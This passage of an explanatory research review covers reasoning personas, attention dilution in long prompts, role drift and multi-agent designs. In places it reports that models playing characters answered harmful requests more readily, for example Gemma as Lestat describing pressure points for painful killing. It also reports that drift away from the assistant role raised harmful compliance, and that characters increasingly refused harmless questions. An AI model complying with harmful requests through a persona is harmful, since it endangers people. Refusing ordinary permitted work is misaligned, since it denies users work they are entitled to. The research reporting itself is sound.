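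The match with the text measures whether the strongest direction inside the network corresponds to what the model is writing. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled each paragraph with one of the eight personas. Herrmann and colleagues ranked the personas by their scores in that paragraph and gave the labelled persona 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The table shows the averages. A random ranking would average 0.34. The frequency baseline ignores the activations and always ranks the labels from most to least common. The persona scores beat this baseline in only two models, and by just 0.01 in DeepSeek.

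This is a poor result for a tool meant to show which voice is active. It doesn't prove that the voices are absent, because a model can explore, solve and verify in the same paragraph, and the labelling allowed only one persona per paragraph.

The eight scores also predicted whether the final answer would be correct about as well as a compressed version of the whole last activation did. However, eight random directions did almost as well, so the success can't be due to the meaning of the personas. Many different summaries of the activations apparently contain information about whether the model will reach a correct answer.

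In the DeepSeek model, a high monitor score at the last token was the strongest sign of a wrong answer. The model may still have been uncertain about a hard problem, or it may have reached the 3,072-token limit the researchers set for each response.

For the steering test, Herrmann and colleagues took the five scores that best predicted correctness in each model, then strengthened or weakened those personas in the corresponding paragraphs of new traces. Accuracy rose in three models and fell by 14.5 points in Phi-4-reasoning. Out of 504 questions per model, the three models gained about 4, 11 and 22 correct answers, and Phi-4-reasoning lost 73. The researchers don't report whether the gains are statistically significant, and they had chosen the layer and strength of the steering mostly with other personas. The steering may have damaged Phi-4-reasoning's writing in general, in which case the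 drop would be weak evidence about its personas.

Persona vectors are better suited to measuring a speaker's manner than a speaker's memory. A planner vector may detect that the model is planning, but not which plan a particular voice favours or what that voice remembers of the last objection. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also cautions that the vectors summarise representations and don't fully explain the mechanism behind them.

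### Agents, modes or a habit of writing

If the voices are separate simulated agents, each should have its own state that persists between its turns. Separate agents would explain why the judge finds distinct personalities and why training on conversations helps. The heavy overlap between persona vectors is harder to explain this way. This view also doesn't explain why surprise helps so much more than other conversational features, unless surprise makes one agent interrupt another.

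A single process that changes mode most easily explains the order of the phases and the overlap. The same network reads the problem, tries something, checks it and commits to an answer, using much of the same machinery throughout. On this account, the judge would find several personalities because checking sounds more critical than exploring, not because the voices are separate processes.

The conversational text might also be a style of writing that prompts checking. In ordinary text, "Wait" usually comes before an objection, so once the model has written the word, the most probable continuation is a search for an error. This explains the surprise experiment well, and also why such phrases become more common when the reward depends only on correct answers. It is compatible with a process that changes mode, because the written word could trigger the change.

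The results of *DialogueReason* fit this explanation too, although Shu and colleagues favour explicit characters. They trained two models to reason in dialogue, one built on a base model and one on QwQ-32B. In their example, the first model set up a new scene with new characters for each question. The QwQ version still wrote more of a monologue within each character's turns. On single questions, it did slightly worse than the original QwQ-32B. When given eight AIME 2024 competition problems in one prompt, it got 50% right, compared with 35% for the original, which sometimes drifted between the questions or answered only the first.

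A change of scene or characters would mark where one problem ends and the next begins, which could help a single process as much as a group. The QwQ version had also received extra reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may not come from dialogue. A control model given the same extra training in monologue form, with a heading for each question, would separate these effects.

### Switching off one voice

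A direct test would disable one voice and measure what happens to the others. Researchers could remove the verifier from the activations by subtracting whatever lies in its direction:

new a = a − ((v · a) / (v · v)) × v

Removing one voice's direction using the existing persona vectors would also damage other voices. Herrmann and colleagues found that the solver and verifier vectors had an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.75, so removing the verifier's direction would leave √(1 − 0.75²), or about 66%, of the solver vector's length. Researchers would first have to isolate the part of the verifier vector that the other vectors don't share, then compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random direction of the same strength.

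Researchers would also have to hold the text fixed. If the verifier stops producing text, the solver no longer receives its objections, so even a fully independent solver would continue differently. The researchers should therefore run the model on the same trace with and without the verifier's direction and compare its predictions for the solver's next words.

Even if the verifier can be switched off without affecting the other voices, that wouldn't prove it is an agent, because a spelling checker can also be switched off without affecting the rest of a word processor. A separate process also needs its own changing state, so the test has to include a voice's memory of its earlier turns. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

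| Intervention | Separate agents | One process changing mode | Style that prompts checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the verifier's direction, keep the text fixed | The solver's next words hardly change | The solver's next words probably change as well | Little change while words such as "wait" remain in the text |
| Ban words such as "wait", leave the activations alone | The verifier objects in other words | The model still switches to checking | Checking and accuracy fall |
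| Block attention to a voice's own earlier turns | That voice suffers more than if other turns of similar content are blocked | No special effect on that voice | No special effect on that voice |

Another way to test whether two voices are separate is to combine them. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts pairs of traits by what happens when a model receives both at once: both stay strong, one suppresses the other, or both weaken. If two voices are independent, both should usually stay strong. Suppression would be harder to interpret, because two separate agents could still compete to produce the next sentence.

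The explicit dialogues in *DialogueReason* would be good material for the memory test because their speakers are named. Researchers could swap two names throughout a dialogue without changing any other word. If the model then continued each character based on the turns now under that character's name, it would at least be linking earlier turns to the right speaker. An ordinary trace has no names, so the experimenter would first need a judge to decide where one voice ends and the next begins.

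## What long prompts do to roles and instructions

A model has to pick a few tokens out of all those in its window to link a speaker to earlier turns or find the paragraph that introduced Tobias. That paragraph stays in the key-value cache, but the weights in each attention head add up to one, so each additional token leaves less weight for the others. Researchers call this attention dilution.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) separates dilution from two other problems. The first is the time and memory that long prompts require. Comparing every token with all earlier ones takes time proportional to the square of the length, and the cache grows to about 328 gigabytes at a million tokens in the 80-layer example. The second is that as more layers add to the residual stream, an early layer's contribution becomes a smaller fraction of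 what late layers receive. This happens in short prompts too, but it can weaken information from far back in the text, which usually enters in early layers.

### How attention thins out

A head turns scores into weights with the softmax formula:

weight(i) = exp(score(i)) / Σ over j of exp(score(j))

Suppose one token out of n is relevant, and its score is 10 higher than the scores of all the others, which are equal. Its weight is then

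e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

where e¹⁰ is about 22,026. The table gives this weight for three prompt lengths. It also shows what happens if ten tokens, one for each of ten role descriptions, all have the same advantage of 10.

| Tokens in the prompt | One relevant token | Each of ten relevant tokens | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 10% | 99.6% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 7% | 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 1.8% | 18% |

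To keep a share p, the relevant token needs an advantage of

ln(n − 1) + ln(p / (1 − p))

If all other tokens have equal attention scores, a token needs a score about 10 higher to receive 96% of the attention at 1,000 tokens, and about 17 higher at a million. Every tenfold increase in length adds 2.3. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for irrelevant tokens with varying scores.

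*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) proves that if the vectors have bounded length, a trained head's scores stay between −σ and σ, where σ depends on the head's weights. One token's advantage over another is therefore at most 2σ, and once the prompt is much longer than e^(2σ) tokens, no single token can get most of the attention. This limit may only matter for extremely long prompts, since an advantage of 20 would be enough for hundreds of millions of tokens. The practical question is how large an advantage training produces.

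A question's wording affects how much attention the relevant passage receives. Suppose a passage that repeats the question's words gets an advantage of 10, and a paraphrase gets only 7. At 1,000 tokens, the paraphrase receives 52% of the attention. At 100,000 tokens, it receives 1%, compared with 18% for the literal match. A model can therefore pass a test that plants a conspicuous sentence in a long prompt and still miss the remark that implies Tobias is short of money.

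*LaPA²* (2025) applies the formula to a fixed block of instructions at the start of a text. If all positions have the same average score, the block's share of attention is its length divided by the total length. A role description of 300 tokens then gets 10% of the attention in a text of 3,000 tokens and 0.3% in a text of 100,000. This calculation doesn't describe heads that have learned to attend more to role descriptions, because they give those tokens higher scores.

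With ten equally relevant descriptions, the head outputs an average of ten vectors, and each contributes at most a tenth. This matters when a question concerns the whole cast. When only Tobias is about to speak, the query can include his name, so the other nine descriptions score lower and take little attention weight from his.

### What can counteract dilution

More heads give the model more chances to find the information, since a single head with a large enough advantage can fetch it, and different heads can look up Mara and Tobias at the same time. They don't increase the share of attention that a token gets in any one head.

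Another remedy is to sharpen the scores as the text grows. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) multiplied them by log n. In translation tests, this helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and then translated longer ones, but it had no significant effect when training and test sentences were equally long. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplied the scores by s × log n, where s is adjustable, and reported better retrieval from long contexts. Models gained most when they used this formula from the start of training, but they also got some of the benefit when it replaced the ordinary softmax later.

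If we set s so that nothing changes at 1,000 tokens, an advantage of 10 becomes 20 at a million tokens, and the relevant token gets 99.8% of the attention. However, if a misleading passage outscores the right one, sharpening increases that lead too.

Heads also differ in how sharply they should focus. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that one length-dependent factor for all heads can't be enough, and sets the factor separately for each head. Many models use rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens. *AdaRoPE* also gives each head its own rotation speeds.

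Sparse attention reduces n instead. The model first picks a shortlist of passages and attends only to those. In the example, the relevant token's share of attention rises from 2% back to 96% if it is included in a shortlist of 1,000 tokens, and drops to zero if it is left out.

### Finding one document among ten thousand

The formula doesn't show how much dilution affects a real model. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents and a question, then output the code of the document that best answers it. They used 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, in testing.

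They compared it with a separate search system, which turns each document and question into a vector and picks the document closest to the question. That system has no softmax over the whole collection, so dilution can't affect it. In a third version, the model used its own attention scores at layer 16 to shortlist 256 documents for the later layers. The table shows the percentage of questions in each of two sets for which each system put the right document first.

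| Documents | MS MARCO: plain model | MS MARCO: shortlist | MS MARCO: search system | HotpotQA: plain model | HotpotQA: shortlist | HotpotQA: search system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8 | 96.0 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 75.2 | 95.2 | 98.2 | 97.5 |
| 2,500 | 43.8 | 50.7 | 52.8 | 64.2 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| 5,000 | 18.8 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 20.2 | 0.5 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

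The HotpotQA results are the clearest evidence for dilution. The search system still found most of the right documents among 10,000, so the task remained feasible, but the plain model failed almost completely. Restricting the later layers to a shortlist restored nearly all of the lost performance. Distance can't explain the failure, because the researchers restarted the position count at every document and always placed the question at position 300.

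On MS MARCO, even the search system dropped to 20.2%. The collection contains many near misses for each question, so choosing among them gets harder as it grows. Gemini 3 Flash, without any special training, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test. Gollapudi and colleagues take this as a sign that the collapse isn't specific to their model, but Gemini did only slightly worse than the search system, so much of its decline probably came from the harder choice.

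The researchers measured how much of the small model's attention output at layer 19 came from the right document. The share fell from 91% with 500 documents to 1% with 10,000, while the size of the output shrank by only about 36%. The layer's signal was therefore still substantial, but nearly all of it came from wrong documents.

Some heads could still find the right document when the model could no longer use it. With 5,000 documents, at least one of the 16 heads in that layer gave the right document the highest score for 33% of the questions, but adding up the scores from all the heads put it first for only 6%. Dilution may thus be one reason effective bandwidth is low even though the cache contains the information.

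Scaling the attention scores with log n raised the model's result with 10,000 MS MARCO documents from 0.2% to about 17%. Adding an attention sink instead, an extra slot that absorbs unused weight, raised it only to 2.5%. A sink can reduce the output of a head that has found nothing relevant, but it can't increase the right document's weight relative to the others.

The same team also used LIMIT, a collection of short biographies that is closer to a large cast of characters. Two biographies fitted each question, and either counted as correct. The plain model was right 35% of the time with 46 biographies and almost never with 2,500 or more. With sharper scores and a shortlist, it was right 50% of the time with 46 biographies and still 13.5% of the time with 10,000. The search system was right 17.6% and 2.9% of the time at those sizes. The training collections contained no such biographies,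 and larger models may do much better.

### Frontier models at a million tokens

Early studies of long prompts, such as "Lost in the Middle", found that models often missed a passage in the middle of the text. The leading models of 2026 are far better at finding the right passage, including when several are similar.

MRCR tests whether a model can tell apart nearly identical requests in a long conversation. The conversation might contain eight requests for a poem on the same topic, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% with eight such requests in conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%, so most of the loss at the longest lengths disappeared within one generation.

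The eight requests make it necessary to tell similar items apart, but the answer still comes from one place in the conversation. GraphWalks requires more combination. The prompt lists the connections of a large network, and the model has to name either all points that lead directly to a given point or all points at a certain distance from it. The score, called F1, penalises both missing and wrong points. Citing Anthropic's system card, Agentpedia reports the following results for Claude Mythos 5, which predates Fable 5.2, and for the older Opus 4.8:

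| Task | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Points at a distance, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Points at a distance, a million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to name the points that lead directly to a given point, which is a lookup with several results. It scored 18 points lower at the same length when it had to find points at a distance, which requires following connections step by step. This suggests that length isn't the main obstacle for such a model. It can find the connections but makes more mistakes when it has to follow a series of them.

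OpenAI reports the model's best score at any reasoning setting, so the score doesn't measure what the model can do in a single forward pass. The best score is more relevant to users, who can usually let the model reason too. It implies that a model can find what Mara said on page 900 and still misjudge a plot that depends on a chain of thirty conversations.

### Old values of the same variable

The siblings' story may mention the balance of their mother's savings a hundred times, with a different amount each time. Every mention matches a question about the balance, but only the latest gives the right answer. The earlier mentions make it much harder to pick out than a description of the garden does.

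Suppose a head gives the latest amount a score 3 higher than every earlier amount and practically ignores the rest of the text. After u mentions, the latest amount gets the share

e³ / (e³ + u − 1)

That is 69% after 10 mentions and 17% after 100. The number of pages between the mentions makes no difference in this example.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* studies the simplest version of this problem. The text consists of instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read back the last bit written. Extra ignore instructions take up attention but needn't cause trouble. If they add nothing to the head's output, they only weaken the signal from the written bits, and layer normalisation can restore it by rescaling vectors to a standard size. This works for texts of any length as long as the number of write instructions stays below a fixed limit. If a text has many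 more write instructions than the training texts did, dilution can lower accuracy.

Rescaling couldn't have fixed the document search in the same way, because the wrong documents added strong signals of their own, and enlarging the whole output would have amplified those too.

A model may therefore keep track of Ines's plans through a lot of added scenery if the story states them clearly once. Characters whose loyalties change in every scene are harder to track, even in a shorter text. Numbering the updates or writing a dated summary can help the model pick the latest entry over older ones, because a query then has something more specific to match than "the balance". The eight poems in MRCR also compete with each other, and GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that strong models can separate a handful of similar items, but it doesn't show how well they handle hundreds of updates to the same variable.

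### A hundred rounds in character

A model can lose a role's manner and values while still recalling the facts. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models: two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The character's description stayed at the start of the prompt throughout.

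The conversations lasted more than 100 rounds. In one kind, the user interviewed the character about childhood, work and opinions. In the other, the user asked for everyday help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. Each model's longest conversation had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens and fitted easily into that model's context window.

To measure the effect of length, the researchers cut each conversation at ten points, from the beginning to the end, and added the same test questions at each point. Another model judged most of the answers. It also rated every reply in the conversations from 1 to 5 for the character's knowledge, style and consistency. These ratings were within one point of a human's in 94% of the cases checked, and identical in 64%.

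All three ratings fell over time. In the interviews, the drop became significant only in the last rounds. In the conversations about everyday tasks, the ratings had dropped by round 7 and did not recover. The characters' personality scores moved away from those of the fictional originals and towards those of the same model without a role. The decline was smaller in larger models but still significant in the largest ones.

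The researchers also counted word combinations, such as "Gaston" with "fights", that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones. By the last round, the number of these combinations had fallen by 41%. The model was returning to its usual way of answering rather than producing a confused character.

This return had some advantages, because the characters were at first more likely than the ordinary model to answer harmful requests. When asked how to kill someone painfully, Gemma 3, playing Lestat, described pressure points in the first round but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, however, the characters also refused more and more harmless questions, including one about staging a massacre for a TV show.

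Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the effect of the role description, but they didn't test this explanation. Dilution alone doesn't fit their results well. The description's share of the text shrinks in both interviews and everyday tasks, yet the role faded much faster during everyday tasks, even after the researchers accounted for the number of tokens. One likely reason is that each interview reply gives the model another example of how Lestat speaks, while a reply to an everyday task, such as a list of shortbread ingredients, gives it an example of an ordinary assistant.

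In an earlier study, Li and colleagues (2024) linked drift to decaying attention to the initial instructions. Their experiment had two models talk to each other, which makes it harder to separate the effect of length from the influence of the other model's replies. Luz de Araujo and colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed user messages.

### When the assistant drifts

The default assistant is a role too, and it can fade in the same way. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this in the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions as itself and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They averaged the activations for each role and computed a direction:

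Assistant Axis = average as the default assistant − average over all the roles

This direction closely resembles the main dimension along which the roles differ. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant's end, while bards, hermits and ghosts lie near the opposite end. A model's position on the axis therefore roughly measures how much it is acting as its usual self, but doesn't show which other character it has become.

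The researchers then had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed close to the assistant role during coding and writing help. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody had asked them to play another role. The results were similar with three different models as the user.

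Such drift can matter for safety. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues gave the models a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further a model's first answer was from the assistant's end, the more often it complied with the harmful request, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though both roles were about equally far from the assistant.

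In both studies, the role changed with the kind of conversation, which is why Lestat could turn into an assistant in one while the assistant drifted out of its role in the other. Requests for practical instructions and limited tasks kept Lu and colleagues' models near the assistant's end of the axis, and most of the everyday questions that turned Lestat into an assistant were of this kind. Emotional disclosures and demands that the models describe their inner experience moved them away from that end.

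Lu and colleagues found that the content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the position of the next reply, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on where it was before. This would fit the view that a model reconstructs a role each time it replies. However, a user's tenth message in a therapy conversation reflects the nine before it, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history. *Persistent Personas?* kept the final question the same, and the answers still changed with the conversation before it.

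Lu and colleagues could also hold a model near its usual role by correcting its activations. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and h the activation, they replaced h with

h − min(v · h − τ, 0) × v

The formula moves the position v · h back to the threshold τ if it falls below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. Applying it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by almost 60% on prompts that assign a dangerous persona, with no loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. The method stabilises only the assistant, so if Tobias is supposed to be bitter and unreasonable, it would probably make him less so.

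### Many instructions at once

A role description is itself a set of instructions, and even one can make a model slightly worse at following others in the prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, models that played a character were usually less accurate on IFBench, which tests whether a model meets precise requirements, such as using at least four different conjunctions. The difference was smaller in larger models. Accuracy also declined steadily during conversations about everyday tasks.

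How many instructions a model can follow depends heavily on whether success means following most of them or all of them. If a model follows each of 20 instructions 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it follows an average of 19 but follows all 20 in only 36% of its replies. With 100 instructions and 99% reliability for each, it follows all of them 37% of the time. A model that seems to reach its limit at 20 or 100 instructions may just have a small, independent chance of failing each one.

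Real instructions aren't independent, and they matter at different moments. A ban on a word matters whenever the model might use it, while a rule about the last sentence matters only at the end, so the model doesn't need to attend equally to a hundred rules at every token. If it can reason in writing, it can also check a draft against the rules one by one, which avoids most of the competition between rules within a single attention head.

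New instructions can also displace old ones. According to OpenAI, its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. The company says GPT-6 Astra can accept new requirements and answer side questions without dropping the larger task.

### Three ways to lose Tobias

If Tobias mentions his colleagues at work, the model has failed to use the fact that he lost his job. The sentence stating that fact is usually still in the cache, and a direct question about his job may well get the model to use it, although users would call the mistake forgetting. The information is gone only if the text has left the window. When a long session fills the window, the software may replace earlier text with a summary, and OpenAI acknowledges that such summaries can leave out details. Its Codex software can now let Astra keep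 separate notes and search the earlier text.

If Tobias says that he has promised the house to a developer, the model has attached a fact about Mara to the wrong person. This can happen in a short prompt too, for example if the signals that link facts to names are weak, as they were in the middle of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lists. A measure of how assistant-like the model sounds wouldn't detect the error, since Tobias might sound convincing while presenting Mara's secret as his own.

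If Tobias calmly lists the pros and cons of selling and offers to draw up a timetable, the model has slid back to its default assistant role, though it may still remember everything it should about his job and his sisters. The experiments with Lestat and the other characters mostly measured this kind of loss, so they are weak evidence about how often long prompts make a model confuse two characters.

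Repeating the role description should help most with facts that the model fails to retrieve. The benefit depends on where the copy is placed. In the softmax example with a million tokens, a second copy anywhere in the text raises the description's total share of attention only from 2% to 4%. But in the sliding-window layers of a model like Gemma 4 12B, which can't attend to page one directly, a copy just before Tobias's next line would get 96% of a head's attention.

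Repeating the role description near the end of the prompt could also slow the model's return to sounding like an assistant, since recent text strongly influences which role it plays. This may not be enough if the previous fifty replies all sound like an assistant. Luz de Araujo and colleagues propose keeping the role description but retrieving only the parts of the conversation relevant to the current question, which would also remove many of the replies that draw the model away from its role.

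Repetition does less to stop the model from mixing up characters. Ten descriptions repeated together before every line are as easy to confuse as they were at the start, so it is better to repeat only the description of the character who speaks next. That description also has to be up to date. If Tobias told his sisters in chapter three that he is unemployed, repeating his original description in chapter nine puts outdated information closer to his next line than the correct information, and he may start hiding his unemployment again.

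## One shared context or a separate context for each role

The surest way to keep Mara's secret out of Tobias's lines is to keep it out of the text the model reads when it writes them. Software can do this by giving each of the three siblings a separate context, so the same model plays each role in its own conversation.

Comparing the two designs tests the three views in practice. If one context can run several roles, giving each role its own context should improve little except speed. On the single-thread view, accuracy should also be similar, because the model writes the roles in turn either way, but there is no reason to expect knowledge to stay with the right role. If the bottleneck is how much information attention can move, separate contexts should help when the shared context is long and cluttered, and hurt when an answer has to combine knowledge from several roles.

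### What each role can see

With a shared context, the user puts all three descriptions into one prompt, and every sibling's lines add to the same key-value cache.

With separate contexts, the software starts three conversations, each with the public facts and one sibling's description. It requests a line from Mara's conversation, copies only what she says aloud into the other two, and then requests a line from Tobias's. Mara's promise to the developer never enters Tobias's context, so no attention head can attend to it there. The software also has to keep any hidden reasoning the model wrote for Mara out of the other conversations, since it could mention the promise.

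Many systems lie somewhere in between:

| Design | What the model can draw on when it writes for Tobias |
|---|---|
| One author writes the whole scene | All three descriptions and everything written so far |
| One chat, with each description added at that role's turn | The descriptions of everyone who has had a turn, and everything written so far |
| Group chat of separate agents | His own description and every message in the chat |
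| Separate contexts | His own description and what others said in his presence |

When agents share a group chat and each reads every message, they divide the work but all see the same context. If they post their reasoning there, nearly everything one agent works out reaches the others.

### One model in every role

Most multi-agent systems use the same model for all their agents. One agent might write a program, a second review it and a third format the answer. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) examines whether one model can play all these roles in a single chat.

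The formal argument is short. Let b be the model, p the current role's prompt and h the history. Under both designs, the next message comes from the distribution

b(message | p, h)

If the first message has the same distribution under both designs, so does the second, and so on to the end of the transcript. The proposition has three conditions. Tools must always return the same result for the same input. The visible history and the tool results must determine whose turn is next. The model must choose its tokens deterministically, or with the same random numbers in both designs. The proposition also requires every role to read the same h, which is implicit in the notation, so it doesn't cover characters who keep secrets from each other.

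The experiments didn't quite meet it either. The researchers added each role's prompt to one growing chat and kept everything before it, while the separate agents used independent calls that contained less text. The table compares the two setups on workflows designed by a search program called AFlow, with GPT-4o mini in every role.

| Benchmark | Score, separate agents | Score, one chat | Cost, separate agents | Cost, one chat |
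|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | $0.39 | $0.28 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | $1.13 | $0.70 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | $2.34 | $2.04 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | $1.44 | $0.53 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | $0.77 | $0.35 |

The paper's description of the single chat as matching or slightly exceeding the separate agents is fair for programming, but on the other four benchmarks the single chat scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower. With OneFlow, the paper's own method for producing workflows with fewer agents and longer prompts, the single chat was never worse than the separate agents and at most 0.7 points better.

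The savings come from the key-value cache. Suppose a task takes 2,000 tokens and five agents each write 500. If each agent reads the task and all earlier replies from scratch, they read 2,000 + 2,500 + 3,000 + 3,500 + 4,000 = 15,000 tokens. A single chat processes the task and each reply only once, which is at most 4,000 tokens before the last agent writes. This works only if the role prompt comes at the end. If each agent's text began with its own role prompt, every later cache entry would depend on that prompt, and no other role could reuse those entries.

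The dollar figures assume perfect cache reuse, because the researchers could not control a commercial model's cache. They measured real speeds with the open model Qwen-3 8B, and the gain was much smaller. The AFlow workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem in one chat and 55.0 with separate calls. The OneFlow workflow was slower in one chat, at 1.7 problems per second instead of 2.5.

Each turn in these workflows needs only one role, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the model ran the roles in parallel.

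### More agents on the same question

Multi-agent systems often look better than single agents because they generate more text. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent arrangements, giving each the same maximum number of reasoning tokens. The arrangements included a debate and a chain of workers who pass messages forward, and the test questions required several facts.

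Their theoretical argument is that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context it came from. If Y is the right answer, C the full context and M the messages between agents, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Anyone who has C could write M and then decide exactly as the reader of M would, so the best possible use of C is at least as good. If the agent for Tobias reports only that he wants to keep the house, an agent that must predict his vote at a given price has lost the fact that he has no job.

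With 1,000 reasoning tokens, the single agent got 41.8% right on average across four models and two question sets, and the five arrangements got 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent got 42.6% and the arrangements got 38.7% to 42.3%, so most of them had almost caught up. In some cases an arrangement beat the single agent. For example, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% on the harder set, while the single agent scored 41.9%, or 45.5% when its prompt asked for more analysis first.

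The inequality applies to a perfect reader, and a real model may use a long or damaged context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the context for one of the smaller models. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain of workers was clearly better at 70%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent still led, but by less. This gives the bandwidth view only limited support, since ordinary clutter didn't make splitting worthwhile in this test.

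Adding more agents to a group chat can also make the answers worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight agents discuss a question for three rounds. Each agent had its own personality and expertise, but all read the entire history. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell as the number of agents grew. With models of about 70 billion, it typically rose and then fell, though in abstract algebra Llama-3.1-70B scored 27 points lower with eight agents than with one.

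Longer discussions also make the context longer, so the researchers padded all discussions to the same length with neutral text. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. They conclude that coordination causes the decline, not long context. But neutral padding competes for attention much less than seven other opinions on the same question, so the test rules out length alone but not interference between similar messages. The samples were also small. With 17 questions asked three times each, the rise from 61% to 73% is six more correct answers out of 51.

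### When one author knows every secret

The tasks above all have a right answer and involve no secrets. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su et al., 2024) studied social situations in which each character has a private goal, using GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B in three designs. In the first, one model was given both characters' secrets and wrote the whole dialogue. In the second, two agents had separate contexts, and each was given only its own character's secrets. The third also used two agents, but each was given both characters' secrets. GPT-4 scored how well the characters reached their goals.

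The single author did much better than the agents with private information, and human judges found its dialogues more natural. In bargaining over second-hand goods, 94% of its dialogues ended in a deal, compared with 30% of the agents' dialogues.

Such success is misleading because much of it depends on knowledge the characters couldn't have. In one task, two strangers at a party each had a list of friends and had to find the one they shared. On average, the single author first mentioned this friend 13% of the way through the conversation, and the separate agents 39%. Asking about the right person almost at once doesn't show that a stranger has a good way of searching, and these scripts would give a wrong estimate of how quickly people find common ground.

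The third design shows that hidden information explains only part of the gap. Agents who could read each other's lists did about as well as the single author in the search for a mutual friend, but agents who shared information did significantly worse in bargaining. A single author also controls both sides, and can have the buyer and the seller concede at the right moments.

Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on the single author's dialogues and ran it in separate contexts again. It reached a deal in 93% of the bargaining scenes but hardly improved at finding the friend. It had learned to be agreeable and to guess a name early, which fails when the name isn't in the context.

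### Models that know a boundary and cross it

No one appears to have repeated this three-way comparison with current models. The closest newer test is in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), which put information into the model's prompt and marked it as something the character couldn't hear, see or understand. In one scene, two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a character who knows no Spanish has to tell a companion what they said.

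A correct word in the reply could be a lucky guess, so each scene has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. The measure is

net use = share of replies with the scene's own fact − share with the twin's fact

A guess that ignores the hidden fact is equally likely to match either version, so guesses cancel out. The result is 100 points if every reply reveals its own scene's secret and none contains the twin scene's.

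Across 11 open models, net use was 67 points for foreign speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. Private messages, tested in further scenes, also gave 72. When Zhang asked the models separately what the character could perceive, most answered correctly. In the foreign-speech scenes where they did, net use was still 68 points, so the models could represent the limits of a character's knowledge without applying them to what the character said.

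Most of the proprietary models kept each role's knowledge separate. In the main tests, leakage was at most 1 point for GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, and at most 5.4 points for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character knew, but more reasoning effort reduced this to 3. A shared context therefore doesn't necessarily cause a leak, at least in short scenes with one hidden fact.

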